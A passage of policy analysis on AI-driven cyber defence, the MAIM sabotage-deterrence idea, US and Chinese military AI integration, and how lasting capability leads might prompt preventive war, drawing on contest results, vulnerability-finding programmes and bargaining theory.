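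Attackers often enter a network through a flaw in its software, such as a missing check on incoming data. Developers have long searched for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Language models can direct that search by reading the code, picking out suspicious parts and writing small programs that generate inputs likely to reach those parts.

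DARPA tested this approach in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. A system had to prove that a flaw existed by producing an input that triggered it, and fix the flaw by writing a patch that removed it without breaking the program. A patch could earn six points and a proof two, and a system lost points if too many of its submissions were wrong. Two-thirds of the scored tasks covered only newly changed code, where a developer would want to catch a flaw before release.

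The finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, competitors found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task.

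No single system achieved all of this, and the organisers made the search easier by supplying test programs that gave the systems a way into the code. But the contest also showed that good results do not require the most advanced models. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, chose mid-tier models and split the work into small, well-defined steps. Much of cyber defence can therefore remain a narrow application of AI, even for a state with no frontier project.

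AI companies have since given defenders early access to stronger models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the public because attackers could misuse it. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, and in August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a similar expansion through security companies.

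Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. Mythos Preview also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By November it had reported 37,966 findings of all severities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of these and marked only 217 as fixed, or 0.6% of all the findings reported. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

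Some of the findings were also wrong. Outside experts checked 1,752 that Mythos Preview had rated serious and confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as serious. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and decided that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and that a shortage of people to check them was limiting its progress.

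The count by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, understates the programme's effect. The ledger cannot include all the partners' own repairs, since Mozilla alone made more than 217. Organisations that control their code and employ people to fix it have moved much faster than volunteers. Anthropic's customers used a separate tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that reviewers using the company's security software had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, though many of those may be minor.

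A patch protects nobody until users install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that even flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, as Poireault's magazine reported in October.

Until then, defenders can watch for intruders. Monitoring software learns which machines normally exchange data and when people log in, then flags departures, such as an office account copying engineering files at night. AI agents can investigate each alert and cut off a suspicious account. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, recently used such agents to help detect a breach almost at once. Such monitoring can catch an attacker who enters through a flaw nobody else knows about.

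### Whether defence gains in the long run

Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders must protect everything. The RAND study by Burdette and colleagues argues that AI could begin to reverse this. In ScienceBlog's summary of the argument, the largest gain would come from better code rather than better firewalls. If AI tools removed most flaws before anyone used the software, attackers would have far fewer ways in. The study recommends that the US military use AI to increase its "cyber resilience".

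A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows how this might happen. Suppose a network has n flaws and an attacker has a probability q of finding and using each one. Then

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If there are 100 flaws and the attacker has a 5% chance of getting in through each, the attacker gets in 99% of the time. Removing half the flaws only lowers that to 92%. Removing 90 lowers it to 40%, and removing 99 lowers it to 5%. A rival might therefore see little change in its access during years of patching and then lose most of it quickly.

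AI also helps attackers search for flaws. If it doubled the attacker's chance with each flaw to 10%, a network with ten flaws would again be open 65% of the time, and defenders would have to remove five more flaws to bring that back to about 41%. The long-run case for defence depends on developers removing flaws faster than attackers get better at finding the rest.

So far there is limited evidence that they are doing so. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, reports that the share of applications with a major flaw has been falling, but about 80% still have at least one flaw of some kind. It also finds that the backlog of unfixed problems is growing and that AI "is not yet delivering more secure software". RAND's argument is strongest for new code, but armies, power companies and AI developers all rely on much old code.

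Other assessments predict that attackers will gain first. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2026 that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term because it makes finding flaws, writing attack software and deceiving staff much quicker. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) also suggests that AI may widen the attacker's advantage, partly because the most powerful models need a lot of computing power to run. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collected nine existing arguments for each side and found no single answer. These views are compatible with RAND's if the balance shifts over time, but nobody can say when the shift would come.

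RAND's researchers also warn that the AI tools would become targets. A program that monitors a whole network needs access to most of it, so an attacker who took control of the program would gain the same access. An army that used the same monitoring system everywhere might suffer fewer intrusions but much worse ones.

### The comparison with missile defence

In the nuclear stand-off, a state's defences could alarm its rival as much as its weapons did. Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one of them buys 100 interceptors that never miss. Against a full attack, the interceptors would stop only a tenth of the missiles. But if their owner struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's missiles, they could stop all 100 that remained. Missile defence can therefore make a first strike more tempting, and a rival has reason to fear it even if the owner wants only protection.

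The United States and the Soviet Union responded with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which barred nationwide missile defences and allowed each side only a small number of interceptors. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the treaty as a deliberate effort to preserve mutual vulnerability, and want states to keep AI projects vulnerable in the same way. They consider hardening massive datacentres extremely costly and unwise, and warn that even rumours of it could alarm a rival. They suggest formal understandings that neither side will attempt it.

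Hendrycks and Khoja add that hardening would take time and money from AI research. They argue that if a state went ahead anyway and refused demands for transparency, its rivals would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions.

The parallel is imperfect because MAIM relies on a different kind of threat. During the Cold War, a state could make deterrence more stable by hardening its missile silos, since the missiles inside would survive to retaliate. Defending cities made deterrence less stable because it weakened the other side's retaliation. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, so protecting the project directly weakens the threat.

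Software patches also differ from missile defences, which have one purpose and need large radars and launch sites that satellites can count. A patch takes up no physical space and protects hospitals as well as AI companies. If a foreign intelligence service loses access to a network, it may not know whether the owner discovered the spying or just installed that month's updates. The ABM comparison is therefore a much stronger argument for limiting buried datacentres than for limiting patching.

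Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend some of the security work that would make sabotage less effective. To keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", they want AI developers to patch known vulnerabilities and guard against disloyal employees. In principle, a developer could be secure enough to stop criminals but still vulnerable to a major intelligence service, which has the resources to find flaws that the software's maker does not know about. But AI tools now find thousands of previously unknown flaws, and patching them keeps out spies as well as criminals. As these tools improve, it will be harder for a developer to be secure against terrorists but still open to sabotage by foreign states.

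### What saboteurs could still do

Better network security would weaken some methods of sabotage far more than others. The table lists the main methods discussed by Hendrycks et al. and by Hendrycks and Khoja, with an estimate of how much AI cyber defence could weaken each.

| Method | Likely effect of AI cyber defence |
|---|---|
| Spying through phones and office software | Large, once the makers fix the flaws |
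| Secretly degrading a training run | Large if monitoring detects the interference |
| Insiders who tamper with models or data | Moderate, because monitoring can flag unusual access |
| Cyberattacks on power and cooling | Small at first, because old control systems are hard to patch |
| Blocking supplies of AI chips | Almost none |
| Missile strikes on datacentres | None |

A determined rival would therefore still have several ways to stop a project. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a powerful state could cut off a rival's supply of the best AI chips for months or years, because few of the supply chains could withstand such pressure. Insiders could tamper with the chip factories as well as the models. No defence currently protects an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally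 and could raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the construction.

Power supply is a particularly durable weakness. Operators of critical infrastructure often leave software unpatched for years, sometimes decades, because the equipment must run without interruption, the software's developer has gone out of business or other machines depend on the old version. A frontier project might secure its own computers and still rely on a power plant with 20-year-old control software. Some equipment damaged in an attack could take years to replace.

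Armed forces probably face similar delays. A radar or command system may stay in service for decades, and its operators cannot always switch it off for an update during a crisis. Little public evidence shows how quickly militaries install patches, but AI that finds a flaw in a day will not help much if the next maintenance period is a year away. New cloud-based systems such as Maven are likely to benefit well before older weapons do. Because an enemy can attack the oldest part of a linked system, these delays limit how much cyber defence can add to an aggregate advantage in the near future.

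AI will also give saboteurs new abilities. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of expert hackers is the main reason cyber operations have not achieved strategic results, and that AI will ease this shortage. A rival with good models might therefore replace lost access faster than defenders could remove it. A state whose models were a year behind would find this much harder, so the threat of sabotage might survive only between evenly matched states, although a weaker state needs it most.

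Losing covert methods would matter even if saboteurs kept others. MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage and covert interference because governments can use them at little risk. A hypothetical rival might have a cyberattack with an 80% chance of stopping a project and insiders with a 30% chance. It also has missiles that would work 90% of the time, but there is only a 10% chance that its leaders would dare to use them, so the missiles have a 9% chance of stopping the project. If the three are independent, the rival has an 87% chance of stopping the project. If better defences cut the cyberattack's chance to 20%, the total falls to 49%.

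Some governments might decide that a frontier project was worth a 49% risk. The rival could restore the original threat only by convincing them that it would use missiles, which would make any confrontation more dangerous. It would also have less information for choosing targets if it lost the access that Hendrycks and colleagues expect a flaw in Slack or the iPhone to provide. It might then strike too late, or attack a datacentre that was only running services for consumers.

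### Telling ordinary defence from the defence of a frontier project

A simple rule would let states secure ordinary networks but forbid them to harden frontier projects. It would be easy to apply to physical measures, because satellites can detect a datacentre being built underground, air defences around it or a power plant built only to serve it. These measures do little to protect banks or hospitals, so a rival could reasonably question their purpose.

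AI companies' software is much harder to separate from everyone else's. The open-source projects that Mythos Preview scanned support much of the internet and, as Anthropic notes, much of its own infrastructure. Volunteers who fix a flaw in one of these projects help protect Anthropic's computers along with millions of others. Phones and workplace messaging are shared in the same way, so an engineer at Apple or Slack who fixes a flaw may unknowingly end a foreign intelligence service's access to every American AI company.

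Governments are also pressing for faster patching everywhere. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company leaders to act within months, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that every business that uses software strengthen its defences, ideally on the same timescale. A rival that objected would in effect be asking these countries to leave their hospitals and power grids open to criminals.

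Some of this work helps both sides. Anyone, including a Chinese AI company, can install a patch for open-source software, and DARPA arranged for all seven finalist systems to become open source. Such improvements would make both American and Chinese projects harder to sabotage, which would weaken MAIM without giving either country a lead. Early access to the strongest models is less even, because the companies choose who gets it. Anthropic plans to extend its programme with the American and allied governments, and says it aims to give the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage". That advantage is meant to be over attackers in general, including any foreign state planning sabotage.

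Frontier developers may gain the most. In 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". But these companies own much of their code and can pay people to repair it, so they are closer to Mozilla's position than to an overworked volunteer's. They can also use a new model on their own networks months before outsiders see it. A project could therefore become harder to sabotage as its models improved, just when its rivals had the strongest reason to stop it. To outsiders, this defensive work would look much like the security updates that governments are urging everyone else to make.

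## Integration, imitation and how long a combined lead lasts

A patch for open-source software protects both sides. Rivals can also buy or copy most drones, planning programs and image-recognition tools. A lead built from such tools lasts only if a rival needs much longer to combine them than to obtain them. The United States and China are both trying to combine theirs, and neither has found it easy.

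### What joins separate tools into one force

Suppose a drone photographs an enemy radar. Before a missile battery 80 kilometres away can use the picture, the drone's software has to attach a position and time in a format the battery's computer can read, and a network has to carry the message through jamming. The battery's crew needs training to trust a report from a machine it has never seen, and doctrine, the official guidance on how units fight, has to give someone the authority to fire based on that report. After the battery fires, its supply program should automatically order another missile.

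Data is often the first obstacle. In March 2021 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that staff had to copy Navy data to a hard drive and fly it to an Air Force network before other units could use it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Improvement was slow, and in 2024 the manager of an Army AI project told reporters that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. Steckler also quotes a Navy technology officer who said the service captures only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce.

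Common software standards reduce the work of connecting tools. If engineers link every pair separately, n tools need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten tools and 1,225 for fifty. If all the tools follow one standard, each needs a single connection, so fifty tools need only fifty. An army can then replace one tool without rewriting its links to all the others. But a flaw in the standard affects everything connected to it.

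Two American attempts to pair drones with Apache attack helicopters show how much depends on organisation. In Iraq in 2006, a unit called Task Force ODIN flew the two together and kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned. Its commander told Steckler that the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%, which would cut the failure rate by up to three-quarters. From 2014 the Army tried again with the Shadow, an older reconnaissance drone that took longer to launch than the Apache and could not fly in some wind and rain that the Apache could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme until 2025.

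The comparison is imperfect, because the drones and missions differed and the 95% figure comes from the man in charge. Still, the second attempt did worse despite eight more years of technological progress. Steckler, whose squadron flew Shadows, blames a culture that treated the drone as an accessory for helicopter pilots and rewarded officers for reporting success.

### The Pentagon's plan to combine its tools

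On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy meant to turn the US military into an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, is organising the work around seven lead projects, each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months.

Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons. Agent Network develops AI agents that help manage a battle, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. On the intelligence side, Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant is supposed to make deterrence more dynamic, but the strategy gives it only one sentence and doesn't make clear how it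 would do so. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million staff, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Hegseth's orders on data and software may do more for integration than any of these projects. Each service had 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data, and anyone who refuses a data request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Programme managers must use open interfaces so other companies can connect new tools without the original contractor's help. The department also wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that the military should use AI to "compound the lethality" of its forces, and the accumulation argument depends on something close to that effect.

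Most of the early results are usage figures. GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users within five months, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American military AI. A soldier who drafts an email with a chatbot counts as a user, so the figure is weak evidence that units fight better. The strategy also calls for measures of AI's effect on missions, but these are much harder to get.

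In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots across all the services. It is to have "service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment as well as direct operations. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's target date is 1 October 2027, and that until then a team called Project Agincourt will try out ways for troops and engineers to improve weapons together. The services are also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the new command.

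The plan has grown quickly. In April Hegseth promised only a "sub-unified" command, a smaller body inside an existing one. The budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group rose from about $226 million to about $54 billion, nearly 240 times as much, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). With the other drone and counter-drone programmes, the total is $74 billion, which Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) describes as an attempt to triple spending in this area. Congress has to approve the money and pass legislation for the command itself.

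Even if everything opens on schedule, the command will bring together only uncrewed weapons, leaving supply software, intelligence and cyber defence with other organisations. It may also compete with commands that have started their own projects. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up a body with almost the same name five months earlier (SOUTHCOM, 2026).

### Eight obstacles to adoption

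Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment groups the barriers to military AI into eight kinds, based on interviews with officials, soldiers and companies. It focuses on autonomous drones, which are harder to adopt than software alone, so the table probably shows the harder cases.

| Obstacle | Example from Steckler |
|---|---|
| Technical limits | Object-recognition models small enough for a drone perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions |
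| Culture | The Army kept pairing Shadows with Apaches after units had stopped using them |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk to pay for a drone better suited to jamming |
| Industry | One manufacturer says that building drones in America costs 100 times more, because of limits on Chinese parts |
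| Testing | An uncrewed Navy helicopter flew a year after its contract but needed six more years to be cleared for operations |
| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 delayed an AI software update because he was unsure of using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

A new tool has to get past all eight obstacles, so modest difficulties compound as failures do in a kill chain. If tools had an independent 80% chance of clearing each obstacle, only 17% would end up working as intended in ordinary units. Raising each chance to 95% would bring that to 66%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a military could succeed in many trials and change little.

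The obstacles have also lasted. *Eye to eye in AI* (Nurkin and Konaev, 2022) already listed bureaucracy, purchasing rules and culture among them. Steckler points out that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* recommends giving one senior AI leader a term of six to ten years, because a change of this size takes longer than most officers' postings.

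War removes some of the barriers. Ukraine used to take one or two years to test and approve an uncrewed system and can now do it in two weeks. But complex equipment can still take a long time, even when the need is urgent. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, the first arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them consistently. Steckler expects a war with China to remove much of the political and bureaucratic resistance, but thinks that missing factories, technical limits and the complexity of integration would remain. The United States might therefore gain a combined advantage too late to use it in that war.

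### China's effort and its obstacles

Chinese strategists have a longer-standing official vision of AI in war. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, after a stage in which networks and information were decisive. Since 2021 Chinese officers have also discussed what the Pentagon translates as "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network uses AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the enemy's linked systems, and several services strike those points together. The concept needs the same shared data and common networks that Hegseth is trying to build, and its main target is an American force that depends on them.

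China has reorganised its forces to match. In 2016 it replaced seven military regions with five joint commands, in which the army, navy and air force were supposed to plan together. At about the same time, it put a new Strategic Support Force in charge of space, cyber and electronic warfare. In April 2024 it dissolved that force and created a separate Information Support Force to run military networks. The change after eight years suggests that the force's original design had not worked well, and China probably lost some time on it, as the Americans did on the Shadow.

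China's position differs most from America's in industry. Chinese companies hold more than 80% of the world's commercial drone market and, by Steckler's account, about 90% of the American one. China is also on course to dominate the simpler chips that drones use for flight control and communications.

Advanced chips are China's main technical weakness. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future*, Scharre (2026) argues that computing power now plays the role factories did in the industrial age, because a military needs it both to train AI models and to run them at scale. Chinese companies can imitate an American model, but that does not give them the datacentres to run a million copies of it. American export controls keep the best chips and chip-making machines away from China, though the Trump administration approved sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, in January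 2026. No H200s had reached China by April.

Other obstacles are political. China's leaders do not have to bargain with a legislature over old aircraft, but they worry more about loyalty. Every large unit has a political officer beside its commander, which may slow the delegation of decisions to junior officers or software. An anti-corruption campaign has removed many senior generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, whom the Communist Party expelled in October 2025. These removals give other officers good reason not to report that an expensive new system does not work.

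China's forces have not fought a major war since 1979. The Pentagon's strategy counts two decades of American combat data as an advantage "no other military can replicate". Such data does help developers train and test software, but most of it comes from wars against insurgents and much weaker states, so it may be a poor guide to fighting China. Chinese engineers can also study the war in Ukraine.

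In an undated analysis written before the changes of 2026, CSET judged that AI had not yet led the United States or China to reorganise its forces or change how it planned to fight. The American command planned for 2027 would clearly be such a change. China's reforms are harder to classify because they concern networks in general. Outsiders also know less about how Chinese units use their new tools, because American soldiers can describe a failed programme to a researcher, while a Chinese officer who did so would be taking a serious risk. China's obstacles are therefore likely to be larger than they look from abroad.

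### Tools that run on general models

The accumulation argument assumes that a state can build its advantage without a frontier project, and much of the evidence supports this. Steckler finds that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and supply. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a last-stretch guidance module for about $300. The module needs a small vision program, and a better chatbot would not improve it.

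The newest American projects, Agent Network, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, all use general language models, as does part of Maven, so one better model can improve many tools at once. According to Fudan University's analysis, the US military has moved from separate projects to a lasting system that connects frontier models, cloud computing and operational data inside classified networks.

The armed forces can leave building these models to others. In the United States, the builders are the same companies that rivals would be likely to threaten under MAIM. China has its own developers, and Reuters reported in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown an autonomous military vehicle running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A smaller country could get language tools at little cost by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run, but it would depend on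 foreign developers for improvements.

Sabotaging a frontier project would slow the growth of military AI but not stop it. Suppose better general models improve an army's overall capability by 10% a year, and better drones, networks and training improve it by another 18%. Capability then grows about 30% a year and doubles every 2.6 years. If sabotage stopped all progress in general models, the existing ones would keep working and capability would still double every 4.2 years.

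So the assumption holds only in a weaker form. A state can build a large military advantage without its own frontier project, but it needs regular access to the products of someone else's. That dependence is likely to grow as more tools use AI agents. However, Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that many of the benefits of faster decisions would be available well before AI reached human-level generality, which is a reason not to exaggerate this dependence.

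### Precision weapons and the Gulf War

The United States has combined separate military projects into one advantage before. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had far more tanks in Europe, and the Pentagon hoped that accurate weapons would offset them. Different offices and services developed laser-guided bombs, satellite navigation, radar aircraft that could track moving vehicles, and stealth aircraft. In 1978 DARPA began Assault Breaker, a programme that linked an airborne radar to missiles carrying small anti-tank weapons. The complete system never entered service, but the programme led to the JSTARS radar aircraft and the ATACMS missile.

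Soviet theorists recognised early what American sensors and accurate weapons could do together. They called the combination a reconnaissance-strike complex and thought it would undermine their whole plan for a war in Europe. That plan relied on superior numbers and on sending forward successive waves of troops, and an enemy who could find and destroy the later waves on the road would defeat it. In 1984 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, said publicly that such weapons were bringing conventional forces close to weapons of mass destruction in their effect. CSET describes how Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, took up the idea from Soviet writings.

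This history weakens the accumulation argument's premise that states would overlook a combined advantage. No treaty or threshold prompted the Soviet Union to consider the projects together, but its theorists did so because they were looking for threats to their own plans. Fudan University's description of American AI as one connected system is a modern parallel, though it comes from academics, not the Chinese military.

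The first large test came in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Two JSTARS prototypes flew in the war while still in development. Fewer than one in 3,000 coalition soldiers died in combat, though many experts had expected Iraq's army to kill thousands. Many observers concluded that technology had permanently changed war.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed this in a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*. He noted that US Marines who advanced in older tanks without thermal sights also had very low losses. Iraqi troops had made basic mistakes. Many piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed the tanks' positions and did not stop shells. Units also failed to post sentries far enough forward, so attacks surprised them.

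Biddle drew on computer simulations of the tank battle of 73 Easting, in which a small American force destroyed a much larger Iraqi one. When analysts reran the battle with properly dug-in defenders, simulated American losses rose sharply even though the American equipment stayed the same. Losses also rose when analysts removed the Americans' best sights. Biddle argues that advanced weapons and skilled crews made each Iraqi error more damaging, and that neither technology nor Iraqi weakness alone would have produced such a one-sided result.

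If Biddle is right, the Gulf War supports the idea that separate gains combine, but the enemy's incompetence was part of the combination. A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and one battle cannot establish what happened across a whole war. Still, a state that expected its AI tools to repeat the 1991 victory against a well-trained enemy would be overlooking one of the main causes of that victory.

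The lead lasted a long time. The American satellite navigation system became fully operational in 1995, and China did not complete its own global system until 2020. Russia first used long-range precision cruise missiles in combat in 2015, 24 years after the Gulf War. Soviet theorists had recognized the combined advantage long before that, but the Soviet electronics industry could not produce the new weapons in quantity, and the state collapsed in 1991.

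### What a fixed lag implies

Suppose the military capability that AI provides grows at a steady rate, and a rival reaches each level a fixed number of years after the leader. The ratio between them is then

lead = (1 + growth rate)^(lag in years)

If both forces grow 30% a year and the rival is 18 months behind, the lead is 1.3^1.5, or about 1.5 to 1. This ratio stays the same however long the competition continues, even though the absolute difference between the two forces keeps widening. With a lag of five years, the lead is 3.7 to 1.

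The table also shows what the square law implies if each lead is treated as a ratio of fighting strength. All the growth rates and lags are hypothetical.

| Rival's lag | Lead at 30% growth | Share of leader's force lost in winning | Lead at 60% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.07 | 75% | 1.12 |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 43% | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 2.2 | 26% | 4.1 |
| 5 years | 3.7 | 15% | 10.5 |

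If capability grows 30% a year, the rival would have to be more than six years behind for the leader to have the 5.3-to-1 advantage needed for decisive superiority. If the rival is only 18 months behind, capability would have to triple every year. A combined lead can therefore become decisive through a long lag or very fast growth. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, treats fast growth as the main concern.

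The calculation assumes that the rival keeps copying. If the leader instead grows by 30% a year and the rival, working alone, by 20%, the ratio between them doubles about every nine years without levelling off. Starting from 1.5 to 1, it would pass 5.3 to 1 after about 16 years. This slow divergence fits the accumulation argument better than a fixed lag does, but it requires the rival to remain unable to copy for a decade and a half.

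### How quickly rivals can copy

Scharre argues that drones and AI are making military capabilities more equal. In earlier decades the United States could rely on stealth and precision weapons that others lacked, but anyone can now buy or build cheap drones. Chinese AI models trail the leading American ones by only a few months, partly because of adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another company's outputs. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models overall. Scharre expects every military, and many armed groups, to have tools like those the Americans used in Iran.

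Drones are evidence that militaries can copy each other's weapons quickly. The United States copied Iran's Shahed to make its LUCAS attack drone, through a company that may have had as few as fifteen employees. Steckler reports that LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year after the company won a $30 million contract. If the richest military in the world can copy Iran that quickly, Iran's neighbours and China can presumably do the same with American drones. But LUCAS is an easy case because it needs little from the rest of the force beyond an operator to program a target and launch the drone.

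Scharre wants the United States to slow the spread of AI with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which he hopes would stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. In the table, that raises the ratio from 1.07 to 1.5. That margin would be useful but far from decisive superiority, and Scharre calls it a small lead in a constant race.

The argument that integration is hard to copy rests on differences in how armies use the same equipment. Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding, both cited by Steckler, make this argument. Horowitz argues that the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation has to change, and Ding that states gain military advantage by spreading a technology through their forces, not by inventing it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but gave control of naval aviation to its air force, and by the Second World War it had fallen behind Japan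 and the United States. CSET adds that the American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers, and attributes the eventual American advantage to organising and using them better.

Scharre accepts most of this. He notes that Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992 found an average gap of less than three years between the two sides' military technology, so how each side fought must explain much of who won. But a three-year gap may matter more now if technology is improving faster. If military technology improved by a hypothetical 5% a year in that period, a side three years ahead had technology 1.16 times as good as its opponent's. At 30% a year, it would be 2.2 times as good.

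The country with the best tools still has to integrate them, so the difficulty of integration does not automatically favour it. Suppose an American company releases a new kind of model and a Chinese company matches it three months later. If the US military needs three years to build the model into the work of its units and China's needs two, China will have the working capability nine months before the US. At 30% growth, that would put China ahead by about 1.2 to 1. The Pentagon's 30-day target covers only delivery, the shortest part of this process.

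A follower can also avoid the leader's mistakes. American officers have published an account of the eleven years it took to learn that the Shadow drone was the wrong partner for an attack helicopter, so China does not need to repeat them. China would find it harder to see what made integration succeed, such as the wording of a checklist or the way a crew learns when to distrust its software. Satellite photographs of a new drone base would not show how well the people inside work together.

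Weisiger expects a capable opponent to limit the advantage from even a much stronger form of AI by attacking its source, so that the innovator would have to keep replacing what it lost. He thinks the gap is widest between a military that has adopted AI well and one that is unprepared, as Iraq was. China is preparing, and it would probably fall five or more years behind only if its reforms failed while the American ones succeeded. So far, the United States has had more success buying tools than changing its forces to use them.

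## When a gradual shift gives a rival reason to act

A state that expected to fall five or more years behind in military AI would have to choose between trying to catch up and fighting while it still had a good chance of winning. Most research on this choice concerns economic growth, armies and nuclear programmes. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, applies this research to AGI. The central argument holds for any lasting change in relative strength.

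### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so some deal should nearly always leave each of them better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger can promise to keep today's terms, but no court or police force will hold it to the promise. Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and its rival will have to give way because the rival would fare even worse in a war by then. A rival that foresees this may prefer to fight now.

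In this account, both sides agree about who is stronger, and each knows that the other would prefer to avoid war. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but that conquest would have given it a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on Gulf oil. Similarly, a Chinese government that expected no American invasion could still find an American lead in military AI intolerable if it thought the lead would decide every later dispute over Taiwan.

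Fearon sees two possible ways to remove the declining state's reason to attack early. The rising state can limit its new strength or give some of it away, as European powers did when they let their rivals gain territory alongside them. Alternatively, if the declining state could somehow bind itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms, its rival's growth would not weaken its bargaining position. The first remedy would be hard to apply to military AI because a leader could share its software but could not easily share its units' experience in using it.

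### A shift of 30 points, in one step and in ten

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift has to be before the declining state prefers to fight. Two states dispute something of value, such as territory, and the winner of a war takes all of it. Let p be the rising state's present chance of winning, Δ the amount by which that chance will grow, and d the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. By fighting now, the declining state can expect

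(1 − p)(1 − d)

If it waits, the rising state will later insist on at least as much as it could then win by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d). The declining state can keep no more than the rest:

1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

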